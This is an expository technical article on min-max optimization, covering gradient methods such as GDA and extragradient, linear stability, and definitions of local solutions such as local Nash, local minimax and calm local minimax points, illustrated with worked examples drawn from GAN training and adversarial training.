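# Local minimax points and false convergence in nonconvex-nonconcave min-max optimization

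## Min-max problems, gradient methods and stationary points

A min-max problem, also known as a minimax or saddle-point problem, involves one function and two players with opposed aims. The min-player chooses a vector x to make f(x, y) small, and the max-player chooses a vector y to make it large:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

Classical theory covers the convex-concave case, in which f is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. Many problems in machine learning are nonconvex-nonconcave, meaning that f has neither property.

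Adversarial training, a way of making a classifier resistant to small malicious changes in its input, is one source of such problems. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimization, over the network's weights θ, of the expected value of

max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, u + δ, c),

where ℓ is the loss, u an input, c its correct label and S the set of perturbations open to an attacker, for instance a change of limited size to every pixel. The outer problem is nonconvex and the inner one non-concave. In their experiments the inner problem was milder than that suggests. Gradient ascent from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at widely separated local maxima, but with very similar loss values.

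A generative adversarial network (GAN) pits two neural networks against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a minimax game between a generator, which turns random noise into artificial samples, and a discriminator, which scores samples so as to separate artificial from real ones. In the form that Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, use, the generator's parameters θ minimize and the discriminator's parameters ψ maximize

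L(θ, ψ) = E[h(D_ψ(G_θ(z)))] + E[h(−D_ψ(u))], with h(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)),

where z is noise and u a real sample. The problem has convex structure if one can adjust the generated distribution directly. It loses that structure once the weights of a network stand in for the distribution.

Both examples are sequential games, in which one player commits and the other responds after seeing that choice, as Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) stress in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* For convex-concave f, the order doesn't affect the value, because the minimax theorem (under mild conditions on the domain) equates min-max with max-min. For other f, it can matter a great deal. If f(x, y) = sin(x + y), the max-player can answer any x with a y that makes x + y equal π/2, so the min-max value is 1. If the max-player commits first, the min-player can make x + y equal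 −π/2, so the value is −1. The order can also change the solution. In a GAN, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the generator that solves the min-max problem reproduces the data distribution. With the order reversed, the generator's best response is to map all noise to the single point that the discriminator rates most realistic. By convention, the min-player moves first.

### Stationary points and the gradient field

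Let z = (x, y). The gradient ∇f consists of the partial gradients ∇x f and ∇y f. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, consists of the blocks f_xx, f_xy, f_yx and f_yy, where f_yx is the transpose of f_xy. The function f is L-smooth if ‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′. The constant L limits how fast the gradient can change.

A stationary point, or critical point, is a point where ∇x f = 0 and ∇y f = 0. On a constrained domain, the condition is that neither player has a feasible first-order improvement. Algorithms reach such points only approximately, so complexity results concern ε-stationary points. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) requires ‖∇x f‖ + ‖∇y f‖ ≤ ε. Another common choice is the norm of the whole gradient, ‖∇f‖, which differs from that sum by a factor of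 at most √2.

Stationarity is a weak requirement because it allows y to be a poor local maximum of f(x, ·), or even a minimum. A stricter criterion requires a smoothed version of the value function φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) to have a small gradient. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) calls the first criterion "game stationarity" and the second "optimization stationarity". When f is non-concave in y, even evaluating φ requires a global maximization, which is intractable in general, so the usual target is stationarity of f in x and y jointly.

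Each player has a direction of steepest improvement, and together these directions form the gradient field

V(z) = (−∇x f(z), ∇y f(z)).

Some papers instead use the operator F = −V = (∇x f, −∇y f). The vectors V, F and ∇f differ only in the signs of their components, so they have the same length everywhere and vanish at the same points, but the signs determine whether the standard theory of minimization applies.

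### The benchmark from minimization, and why it does not carry over

Suppose a single player minimizes an L-smooth function g by gradient descent, z ← z − η∇g(z), with step size η = 1/L. Each step lowers g by at least ‖∇g(z)‖²/(2L), which is more than ε²/(2L) whenever the gradient norm exceeds ε. If g starts Δ above its infimum, the gradient norm can therefore exceed ε on at most 2LΔ/ε² steps. For L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 20,000 steps.

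The dependence on ε is the best possible. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm improves on 1/ε² in the worst case for this class of functions, even with randomness and access to higher derivatives. The hard functions in the proof have a dimension that grows as ε shrinks. *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions* (2022) establishes that gradient descent is optimal in every dimension, including one, among deterministic methods that use only function values and gradients.

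Gradient descent also tends to avoid strict saddles, which are stationary points where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Near a stationary point, each step approximately multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. This factor is greater than 1 when λ is negative, so such displacements grow. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for η < 1/L, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has measure zero. In the paper's example, g(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, only starting points on the x-axis lead to the saddle at the origin.

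The step count above depends on a quantity that falls at every step. For a min-max problem the natural candidate would be a function whose gradient is V, and in general there is none. The Jacobian of V, its matrix of first derivatives, is

J = [ −f_xx  −f_xy ; f_yx  f_yy ].

If V were the gradient of some function, J would be that function's Hessian and therefore symmetric. Since the off-diagonal blocks of J have opposite signs, symmetry would force f_xy = 0 everywhere. Then f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y), and the players would not interact. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) splits the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and calls the game a "potential game" if the antisymmetric part is zero, which in a min-max problem is the part that describes the interaction between the players.

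The simplest case is f(x, y) = xy, where V = (−y, x) points counterclockwise around the origin. The line integral of V around the unit circle is 2π, so V is not a gradient, because the integral of a gradient around any closed loop is zero. The function f cannot measure progress either, since it changes along V at the rate ‖∇y f‖² − ‖∇x f‖², which can be positive or negative.

Ordinary gradient descent on f in both variables can fail to find a stationary point, even though stationarity amounts to ∇f = 0. Dong and colleagues point out that the guarantee for gradient descent requires f to be bounded below, and that descending in y, the variable meant to maximize f, can drive f to −∞. On f = xy, each step of size η multiplies x + y by 1 − η and x − y by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply x − y by about 13,800.

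Gradient descent on f in both variables also fails under constraints. If x and y must both lie in [−1, 1], descent on xy ends, from almost every start, at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). At (1, −1) the max-player can still raise f by increasing y, so it is not a stationary point of the game. If f is bounded below on the whole space, descent finds ε-stationary points at the usual rate, but it tends to find the wrong ones. At a point where y is a nondegenerate local maximum, f_yy is negative definite, so the point is a strict saddle of f, and the theorem of Lee and colleagues implies that gradient descent almost never converges there.

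Another idea is to minimize ½‖V‖², which is zero at stationary points and positive elsewhere. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, report that this worked poorly in practice and can lead to unstable stationary points or to local minima where V is not zero. The gradient of ½‖V‖² is JᵀV, which can be zero when V is not. For example, for f(x, y) = x + x³/3 − y², the minimum of ½‖V‖² is at the origin, where ∇x f = 1.

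### Four update rules

The standard methods therefore follow V, in one way or another. Gradient descent ascent (GDA) takes a gradient step down in x and a gradient step up in y:

x ← x − (η/τ)∇x f(x, y), y ← y + η∇y f(x, y).

The timescale ratio τ is the max-player's step size divided by the min-player's (Jin and colleagues write γ). For small η, using a ratio τ is much like taking τ ascent steps for every descent step. With τ = 1, the update rule is z_{k+1} = z_k + ηV(z_k).

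The proximal point method evaluates the field at the point where the step ends:

z_{k+1} = z_k + ηV(z_{k+1}).

Since z_{k+1} appears on both sides, every step requires solving an equation, and the method serves mostly as an ideal for cheaper methods to imitate. Extragradient (EG) takes a trial step, then returns to the old point and moves with the gradient from the trial point:

ẑ = z_k + ηV(z_k), z_{k+1} = z_k + ηV(ẑ).

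This takes two gradient evaluations per step. The optimistic method makes do with one new evaluation by reusing the previous gradient:

z_{k+1} = z_k + 2ηV(z_k) − ηV(z_{k−1}).

*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) shows that the extragradient and optimistic methods both approximate the proximal point method. It uses this to derive convergence rates for both methods when f is bilinear or strongly convex-strongly concave.

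### Linear stability

Close to a stationary point z*, the field is approximately linear: V(z) ≈ J(z − z*), with J evaluated at z*. The eigenvalues of J then determine whether small displacements die out. In continuous time, the flow dz/dt = V(z) makes a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ evolve as e^(λt). The point is strictly linearly stable for the flow if every eigenvalue has negative real part. (For τ other than 1, the top row of blocks in J carries a factor 1/τ.)

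In discrete time each GDA step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηλ, and strict linear stability requires every one of these multipliers to have modulus below 1. Since |1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re λ + η²|λ|², an eigenvalue with negative real part satisfies the requirement when

η < 2|Re λ| / |λ|²,

a condition that Mescheder and colleagues state in an equivalent form. In minimization J is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and the limit is just 2/|λ|. Complex eigenvalues can make it far stricter. The function f(x, y) = 0.005x² + xy − 0.005y² is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, and its Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.01 ± i. The flow converges to the origin. GDA does so only for η below about 0.02, a hundredth of what a real eigenvalue of the same size would permit. In a small GAN that they trained, Mescheder and colleagues found most eigenvalues near the equilibrium close to the imaginary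 axis, where this restriction bites.

Linear stability is also only a local guarantee. Huang and colleagues proved that their GAN objective, with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at either real or generated samples, has only eigenvalues with negative real part at equilibrium. But when they used the penalty on real samples alone, on an image dataset with 1,000 modes, training diverged early. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator covered all 1,000 modes. The theorem applies only when training starts near the equilibrium, and a newly initialized network is unlikely to be near it.

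### The game f(x, y) = xy

For f = xy, the eigenvalues of J are ±i, so the linear test for the flow is inconclusive, and the four methods behave differently. The flow has the exact solution x(t) = x(0) cos t − y(0) sin t, y(t) = x(0) sin t + y(0) cos t, which traces a circle around the origin, the only stationary point.

GDA moves along the tangent to that circle, and a straight step along a tangent always lands outside. By Pythagoras,

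(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the distance to the origin grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 145 over 1,000 steps. A smaller step slows this growth but does not prevent it. Changing the timescale ratio does not prevent it either, because the multipliers become 1 ± iη/√τ, whose modulus is still above 1. If the step size at step n is 1/n, the distance approaches about 1.9 times its starting value, and GDA keeps circling the origin.

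Extragradient evaluates the field at the trial point (x − ηy, y + ηx), and its update is

x ← (1 − η²)x − ηy, y ← (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. After 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.007 of its initial value. For a linear field, the proximal point method multiplies a displacement by 1/(1 − ηλ) = 1 + ηλ + η²λ² + …. Extragradient matches this series up to the quadratic term, and GDA matches it only up to the linear term. With λ = ±i the quadratic term equals −η², which is the small inward pull that the trial step adds.

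| Method, η = 0.1 | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1.01 | 145 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic method | 0.9899 (in the long run) | 0.006 |
| Proximal point | 1/1.01 ≈ 0.9901 | 0.007 |

The proximal factor 1/(1 + η²) is a special case of a bound that Mokhtari and colleagues give for all bilinear problems with an invertible matrix. The optimistic method does slightly better than extragradient here with half as many gradient evaluations.

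If the players alternate, so that the max-player responds to the updated x, the multipliers of GDA on xy have modulus 1 for η < 2, and the iterates stay bounded but do not converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) finds the same behaviour in a minimal GAN with one parameter per player. There, the flow has purely imaginary eigenvalues, simultaneous updates have multipliers of modulus greater than 1, and alternating updates have multipliers of modulus 1 when the steps are small enough.

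Extragradient succeeds on f = xy in large part because the problem is bilinear, and thus convex-concave. In *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) constructed almost bilinear games in which extragradient also settles on a cycle. They doubt that bilinear games are a representative test for methods meant to train GANs.

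## What counts as a local solution

At a stationary point, each player can be making the worst possible choice given the other's. The origin is stationary for f(x, y) = −x² + y², yet any move by the min-player lowers f and any move by the max-player raises it. A definition of a local solution has to exclude points where the players can improve in this way. Definitions differ mainly in whether the max-player stays put or responds when the min-player tries a move.

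### Local Nash points

In a Nash equilibrium, also known as a saddle point, neither player can gain by moving alone:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

A local Nash point satisfies these inequalities for all x within some distance δ > 0 of x* and all y within δ of y*, so x* is a local minimum of f(·, y*) and y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·).

The optimality conditions for a local Nash point are the usual single-player conditions, applied to each player separately. If f is twice differentiable and there are no constraints, every local Nash point has ∇f = 0, f_xx positive semidefinite and f_yy negative semidefinite. A stationary point with f_xx positive definite and f_yy negative definite is a strict local Nash point. The mixed block f_xy does not appear in these conditions because the definition varies only one player's variable at a time.

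Even very simple problems can lack local Nash points. For f(x, y) = sin(x + y), Jin and colleagues note that the stationary points lie on the lines where x + y is π/2 plus a multiple of π. On those lines f_xx and f_yy both equal −sin(x + y), so they are both −1 or both 1, and neither case meets the condition f_xx ≥ 0 ≥ f_yy that a local Nash point requires. One player minimizes and the other maximizes the same function of x + y, and either can change that sum alone.

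### Global minimax points

A global minimax point solves the sequential game. The max-player's y* is a global maximum of f(x*, ·), and x* is a global minimum of the value function φ. Written as one line, the condition is

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′) for all x and y.

This condition differs from the Nash condition only in the right-hand inequality, where the max-player now chooses y in response to x. Game theorists call such a point a Stackelberg equilibrium. For sin(x + y), φ equals 1 everywhere, so every point with x + y = π/2 satisfies the condition.

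If f is continuous and both players' domains are closed and bounded, a global minimax point exists. Jiang and Chen, in *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks*, weaken the boundedness requirement. It is enough that, for some u, the set where φ(x) ≤ u is nonempty and bounded, and that for each x in that set, the max-player's choices above some payoff level form a bounded set. Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, even when one exists.

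In unconstrained minimization, a global minimum is also a local minimum and a stationary point. Global minimax points can be neither. The example of Jin and colleagues is

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2π, 2π].

At x = 0 the max-player has two equally good choices, y = π and y = −π, each with payoff 1. If x increases slightly, the peak near π rises and the peak near −π falls; if x decreases, the reverse happens. Near zero φ(x) is therefore about 1 + 0.63|x|, with a minimum at x = 0, and (0, π) and (0, −π) are global minimax points. But ∇x f = 0.2y, which is 0.63 at the first point and −0.63 at the second. At (0, π) the min-player could lower f by decreasing x if y stayed near π, but the max-player could then raise f above 1 by switching to the other peak, about 2π away. A method that uses only the values of f near (0, π) cannot detect that peak.

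### Local minimax points and the response radius

Jin and colleagues keep the sequential structure and confine the max-player's answer to a neighbourhood that shrinks. A point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ in (0, δ₀]

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(x, y′)

whenever ‖x − x*‖ ≤ δ and ‖y − y*‖ ≤ δ. The response radius h(δ) is the distance the max-player may travel to answer a move of size up to δ. It need not equal δ, or even be proportional to it, but it must vanish as δ does. With h = 0 the max-player cannot answer at all and the condition is that of a local Nash point, so every local Nash point is also a local minimax point.

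An equivalent statement does without h. Define the local maximum function

g_ε(x) = max over ‖y − y*‖ ≤ ε of f(x, y).

For continuous f, (x*, y*) is a local minimax point exactly when y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·) and x* is a local minimum of g_ε for every sufficiently small ε > 0.

For f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy at the origin, f(0, y) is constant, so y = 0 is a weak local maximum. The local maximum function is g_ε(x) = −x² + 2ε|x|. It is zero at x = 0 and nonnegative when |x| ≤ 2ε, so the origin is a local minimax point, with response radius h(δ) = δ/2. It is not a local Nash point, because f(x, 0) = −x² is negative for every x ≠ 0.

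The interval |x| ≤ 2ε shrinks with ε, and the definition depends on allowing this. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-convex Smooth Games*, prove that if a single neighbourhood of x* works for all small ε, a local minimax point of a continuous f is also a local Nash point. This is because, for fixed x, g_ε(x) tends to f(x, y*) as ε goes to zero, so in the limit the max-player can no longer respond to x by changing y.

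They also show that checking g_ε along one sequence of radii tending to zero is enough. Enlarging the radius a little cannot lower g_ε(x) at other values of x, and it leaves g_ε(x*) unchanged because y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·). For the same reason, the choice of norm for the neighbourhoods does not matter.

### First- and second-order conditions

On the whole space, every local minimax point of a continuously differentiable f is stationary. The max-player's condition gives ∇y f = 0 directly. For the min-player, let u be a small change in x and v the max-player's best answer within the response radius. Then

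0 ≤ f(x* + u, y* + v) − f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x* + u, y* + v) − f(x*, y* + v),

where the second inequality holds because y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·). The right-hand side is the effect of changing x alone, which is ∇x f(x*, y* + v)·u to first order. Since v tends to zero with u, this is ∇x f(x*, y*)·u plus a smaller error. It can be nonnegative in every direction u only if ∇x f = 0. At the global minimax points of 0.2xy − cos y the argument breaks down because v does not tend to zero.

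The second-order condition comes from computing the max-player's best answer. Around a stationary point,

f(x* + u, y* + v) ≈ f(x*, y*) + ½ uᵀf_xx u + uᵀf_xy v + ½ vᵀf_yy v.

If f_yy is negative definite, the right-hand side is concave in v, and setting its derivative to zero gives f_yx u + f_yy v = 0. The best response is therefore

v = −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx u.

Substituting it leaves the payoff that the min-player actually faces:

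f(x*, y*) + ½ uᵀ(f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx)u.

The matrix in parentheses is the Schur complement of f_yy in the Hessian. A stationary point where f_yy is negative definite and the Schur complement is positive definite is a strict local minimax point. Any local minimax point must have f_yy negative semidefinite, and if f_yy is negative definite, the Schur complement must be positive semidefinite. When f_yy is singular, the Schur complement condition does not apply, and finer tests, covered in a later section, are needed.

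Because f_yy⁻¹ is negative definite, the term −f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive semidefinite. It measures how much the max-player gains by responding. So a point can have negative curvature in x and still be a local solution if the interaction between the players is strong enough.

That happens at the origin for f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². Here f_xx = −2, f_xy = 5 and f_yy = −2, so the origin cannot be a local Nash point: with y held at zero, the min-player lowers f by moving either way. But the Schur complement is

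−2 − 5 · (−½) · 5 = 10.5.

The max-player's best response to x is y = 2.5x, which raises the payoff to 5.25x². A smaller response also works. If the min-player can move up to δ, a response radius of about 0.21δ is enough to make every deviation unprofitable. Jiang and Chen analyze the same function on the square [−1, 1]². There φ(x) = 5.25x² up to |x| = 0.4 and −x² + 5|x| − 1 beyond it, so the origin is also a global minimax point.

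If f_yy is invertible, the equation ∇y f(x, y) = 0 determines y as a smooth function y(x) near (x*, y*), and the Schur complement is the Hessian of f(x, y(x)) at x*. Zhang and colleagues show that (x*, y*) is then a local minimax point exactly when y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·) and x* is a local minimum of f(x, y(x)).

*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reduction with f(x, y) = −y² + xy + x³ + x⁴. The best response is y = x/2, and substituting it gives x²/4 + x³ + x⁴. The three stationary points are (0, 0), (−1/4, −1/8) and (−1/2, −1/4).

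| Stationary point | f_xx | Schur complement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | strict local minimax |
| (−1/4, −1/8) | −0.75 | −0.25 | not local minimax |
| (−1/2, −1/4) | 0 | 0.5 | strict local minimax |

Neither of the two local minimax points is a local Nash point, because when y is fixed, f behaves like a cubic in x near each point and decreases on one side.

### When local minimax points exist

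Local minimax points exist in some problems that have no local Nash points. For sin(x + y), any point with x + y = π/2 is local minimax, because the max-player can cancel a change in x with an equal and opposite change in y, which gives a response radius of h(δ) = δ. The Schur complement at such a point is zero, so the point is not strict, and whether it is local minimax has to be checked directly from the definition.

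Local minimax points can still fail to exist, even on a compact domain. Jin and colleagues use the example f(x, y) = y² − 2xy on the square [−1, 1]². For fixed x this is convex in y, so a local maximum can only lie at y = 1 or y = −1. The point y = 1 is a local maximum for every x below 1, and it remains the max-player's best nearby answer after a small change in x. The resulting payoff, 1 − 2x, decreases in x, so the min-player keeps increasing x. But at x = 1 the payoff becomes (y − 1)² − 1, which has its minimum at y = 1, not a maximum. By symmetry, y = −1 fails in the same way at x = −1. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), where φ(x) = 1 + 2|x| has its minimum. As with 0.2xy − cos y, these points are optimal only because the max-player could respond to a change in x by moving to a distant y.

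Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also local when f is twice differentiable and, for every x, f(x, ·) is strongly concave near its local maxima and all of its local maxima are global. Strong concavity makes the best response move smoothly with x, and the second condition ensures that no distant peak can become higher than the current one. Problems that are strongly concave in y satisfy both conditions. Jin and colleagues note that earlier work has established these properties for several machine-learning problems.

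Ma and colleagues replace this with a weaker condition on the set of global best responses. They require only that, for some fixed constant κ and all x near x*, at least one best response lies within κ‖x − x*‖ of y*. Other best responses may lie farther away. For smooth, unconstrained problems, the condition follows from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in y, which bounds the max-player's shortfall from the maximum value in terms of its squared gradient norm and does not require concavity.

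Even where a local solution exists, its payoff may be far from the value of the game. On the domain used above, 0.2xy − cos y has a local Nash point at about (−1, 2.94), on the edge of the min-player's interval, with a payoff of 0.39. But a max-player who can search the whole interval would answer x = −1 with y ≈ −3.34 and get 1.65, which is worse for the min-player than the min-max value of 1. In adversarial training, the analogue would be a classifier that resists every small modification of the current attack but fails against a different attack.

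### Proximal equilibrium

GAN games are a practical case in which a Nash equilibrium may not exist, as Farnia and Ozdaglar showed through theory and experiments in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (2020).

They proposed the proximal equilibrium as an alternative. The max-player may respond, but pays for the distance it travels:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ of [ f(x, y′) − (λ/2)‖y′ − y*‖² ] for all x and y.

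When λ = 0, this is the definition of a global minimax point. As λ grows, the penalty for responding becomes too large to justify a response, and the condition approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. In Wasserstein GAN problems, the discriminator estimates a transport distance between real and generated data. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the optimal generator in these problems provides a proximal equilibrium.

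For f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, the right-hand side is −x² + 25x²/(4 + 2λ). This is nonnegative for λ up to 10.5, so the origin is an equilibrium up to that value and not beyond.

Any positive penalty on the max-player's distance from y* also rules out distant responses when x is near x*. Suppose that f is continuous, the domain is compact and λ > 0. As x approaches x*, the max-player's best response under the penalty (λ/2)‖y − y*‖² must approach y*. If it approached some other point ȳ, then f(x*, ȳ) would have to exceed f(x*, y*) by at least (λ/2)‖ȳ − y*‖², which is impossible because y* maximizes f(x*, ·). The response radius therefore shrinks to zero, and every proximal equilibrium with λ > 0 is a local minimax point as well as a global one. The points (0, π) and (0, −π) of 0.2xy − cos y are not proximal equilibria for any positive λ. A proximal equilibrium with λ > 0 may not exist.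 For example, y² − 2xy on the square has none because it has no local minimax point.

### Evtushenko's definition and differential Stackelberg equilibria

Evtushenko proposed a local version of the sequential solution in 1974. A point qualifies if it has some neighbourhood W in which it is a global minimax point. Jin and colleagues show that this definition isn't local, although it resembles the usual way to localize one. Their example is again the point (0, −π) for 0.2xy − cos y. It is a global minimax point in W = [−1, 1] × [−2π, 2π], but not in the smaller neighbourhood [−1, 1] × [−2π, 0], which excludes the second peak.

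Every local minimax point satisfies Evtushenko's definition, but a point that satisfies the definition need not be a local minimax point or meet the optimality conditions for one. For example, adding −0.03x² to the same function leaves (0, −π) a solution in Evtushenko's sense, but the gradient there is still nonzero and the Schur complement is negative (−0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02).

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff proposed a sequential notion at about the same time as Jin and colleagues. Their differential Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that ∇y f = 0 defines a smooth best response, and requires a nondegenerate minimum of the payoff along that response. According to Jin and colleagues, this equilibrium coincides with a strict local minimax point when f_yy is negative definite, the standard condition guaranteeing a smooth response. The definition covers the case that is easiest to compute with, but excludes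 the solutions of −x² + 2xy and sin(x + y), where f_yy or the Schur complement vanishes.

### Calm local minimax points

The response radius in the definition of Jin and colleagues may shrink much more slowly than δ. Ma and colleagues show how far this can go with

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ = −(x − y³)².

The max-player can bring the payoff back to zero by choosing y = x^(1/3), so the origin is a local minimax point with h(δ) = δ^(1/3), and also a global one. But when the min-player's move is small, the max-player's response has to be disproportionately large. A move of 0.001 requires a response of 0.1, which is 100 times as large, and a move of 0.000001 requires a response of 0.01, which is 10,000 times as large.

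A local minimax point is calm if some response radius h satisfies h(δ) ≤ κδ for a fixed κ and all small δ. The origin is calm for −x² + 2xy, with κ = 1/2, but not for −(x − y³)². Local Nash points are calm because they need no response, and strict local minimax points are calm because their best response is linear in u to first order. If f is twice differentiable on the whole space and f_yy is negative definite at a local minimax point, the point is calm.

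The extra requirement pays off in the second-order analysis. When v is at most proportional to u, a second-order expansion captures the combined move. At a calm local minimax point it follows that, for every u, there is some v with

uᵀf_xx u + 2uᵀf_xy v + vᵀf_yy v ≥ 0,

whether or not f_yy is invertible. For −(x − y³)² the left-hand side is −2u², which confirms that the origin is not calm. The same calculation shows the cost of the stricter definition, since it discards a point that solves the sequential problem globally.

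Ma and colleagues motivate calm local minimax points with fair classification, which minimizes the largest loss over several categories. With two categories, the max-player chooses a weight y in [0, 1] for the first loss and 1 − y for the second. If the losses are x − x³ and −x³, then f = xy − x³. The origin is not a local Nash point, because with y fixed at 0, f = −x³ decreases as x increases. But if x moves by at most δ ≤ 1, the max-player can keep f from falling below 0 by putting a weight of at most δ on the first loss, so the origin is a calm local minimax point.

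### Constraints and nonsmooth functions

The conditions above do not cover functions with kinks, such as those produced by networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t). They also do not cover constrained problems such as adversarial training, where attacks come from a bounded set. Jiang and Chen extend the conditions to locally Lipschitz functions on closed convex domains by replacing gradients with directional derivatives. For smooth functions on these domains, their first-order condition is constrained stationarity.

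Their second-order condition can be weak. As Ma and colleagues restate it for smooth, unconstrained problems, it requires uᵀf_xx u ≥ 0 only in directions u along which ∇x f(x*, y′)·u stays zero for every y′ near y*. For −y² + xy + x³ + x⁴, ∇x f changes with y′, so the only such direction is u = 0. The condition therefore holds trivially, even at (−1/4, −1/8), which the Schur complement rules out.

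For smooth problems whose domains are defined by equations and inequalities, Dai and Zhang derived a counterpart of the Schur condition. It replaces f with the Lagrangian of the max-player's problem, which is f minus a weighted sum of the max-player's constraint functions. It also adds the curvature of the min-player's constraints and applies only to directions that are feasible and leave f unchanged to first order. Ma and colleagues obtained the same condition under weaker assumptions, without requiring the Jacobian uniqueness condition, and then sharpened it. Their version also allows nonconvex domains.

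### Local robust points

Zhang and colleagues interpret these definitions in terms of what each player knows. At a local Nash point, both players know exactly what the other is doing. At a local minimax point the max-player knows x*, but the min-player knows only that y lies somewhere near y*, and guards against the worst case without knowing how near. If neither player knows the other's exact choice, the result is a local robust point. There x* is a local minimum of g_ε for a sequence of radii tending to zero, and y* is a local maximum of the corresponding worst case for the max-player,

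min over ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε of f(x, y),

for another such sequence. Either sequence may consist of zeros, so local Nash, local minimax and local maximin points (the same notion as local minimax with the order of play reversed) are all local robust points.

The new notion also includes points that are neither local minimax nor local maximin, such as the origin for f = −x² + xy + y². The min-player's worst case is −x² + ε|x| + ε², which has a local minimum at x = 0. The max-player's worst case is y² − ε|y| − ε², which has a local maximum at y = 0, so the origin is a local robust point. It is neither local minimax nor local maximin because if either player stayed at zero, the other would gain by moving in either direction.

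Such a point is hard to see as a solution in an application where one player observes the other. The definition also has a technical weakness, because whether a point qualifies can depend on the shape of the neighbourhoods. Zhang and colleagues give a quadratic function with two variables per player for which the origin is a local robust point if the neighbourhoods are squares but not if they are discs. Whether a point is local minimax does not depend on that shape.

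### Simultaneous or sequential

The main argument for the sequential reading is that adversarial training and GANs are sequential games. The origin of −x² + 5xy − y² is not a Nash point because x could lower the value by moving while y stays at zero, but this never happens in a sequential game, where y responds to x. Problems that have no Nash points can also have solutions under the sequential reading.

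The Nash notion is still useful. It describes players who choose without seeing each other's choices, and the sequential notion does not. A point is local Nash exactly when it is a solution under both orders of play, meaning that it is both local minimax and local maximin. If it is both, the first property makes y* a local maximum with x fixed and the second makes x* a local minimum with y fixed, which together define a local Nash point. At a local minimax point that is not local Nash, the min-player can lower the objective by changing x unless the max-player responds. An algorithm that updates y too slowly can therefore move away from such a point, whereas strict local Nash points attract small-step gradient descent ascent at every timescale ratio, as the next section explains.

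Randomization avoids this choice. If each player may pick a probability distribution over moves, and f is continuous on compact domains, an equilibrium always exists and the order of play no longer affects the value. For sin(x + y), a min-player who chooses 0 or π with equal probability makes the expected payoff zero for every y, and the max-player can do the same for every x. The value of the randomized game is therefore 0, while the two sequential games have values −1 and 1.

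Optimizing over distributions is difficult because they form an infinite-dimensional space. Jin and colleagues show that the min-player can get within ε of the equilibrium value by choosing N points x₁, …, x_N and taking the average of f(xᵢ, y) as its loss. N has to be of order d(LD/ε)² log(LD/ε), where d is the number of the max-player's variables, L is a Lipschitz constant of f and D bounds the diameters of the domains. The resulting problem is again sequential and without randomization, but it is larger and still hard to solve globally.

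For GANs and adversarial training, the sequential notion describes a solution better than the Nash notion does. The Nash conditions are sufficient for a solution but not necessary. In convex-concave problems, the choice between the two does not matter, because every interior stationary point is a saddle point and satisfies all the local definitions.

### Which notion implies which

Throughout the table, f is smooth. On a constrained domain, "stationary" means stationary subject to the constraints. The last column gives an example where the property in the third column fails.

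| Type of point | Is always also | Need not be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | local Nash, global minimax | strict local minimax | xy at the origin |
| Local Nash | calm local minimax, local maximin | global minimax | 0.2xy − cos y at (−1, 2.94) |
| Strict local minimax | calm local minimax | local Nash | −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin |
| Calm local minimax | local minimax | strict local minimax | −x² + 2xy at the origin |
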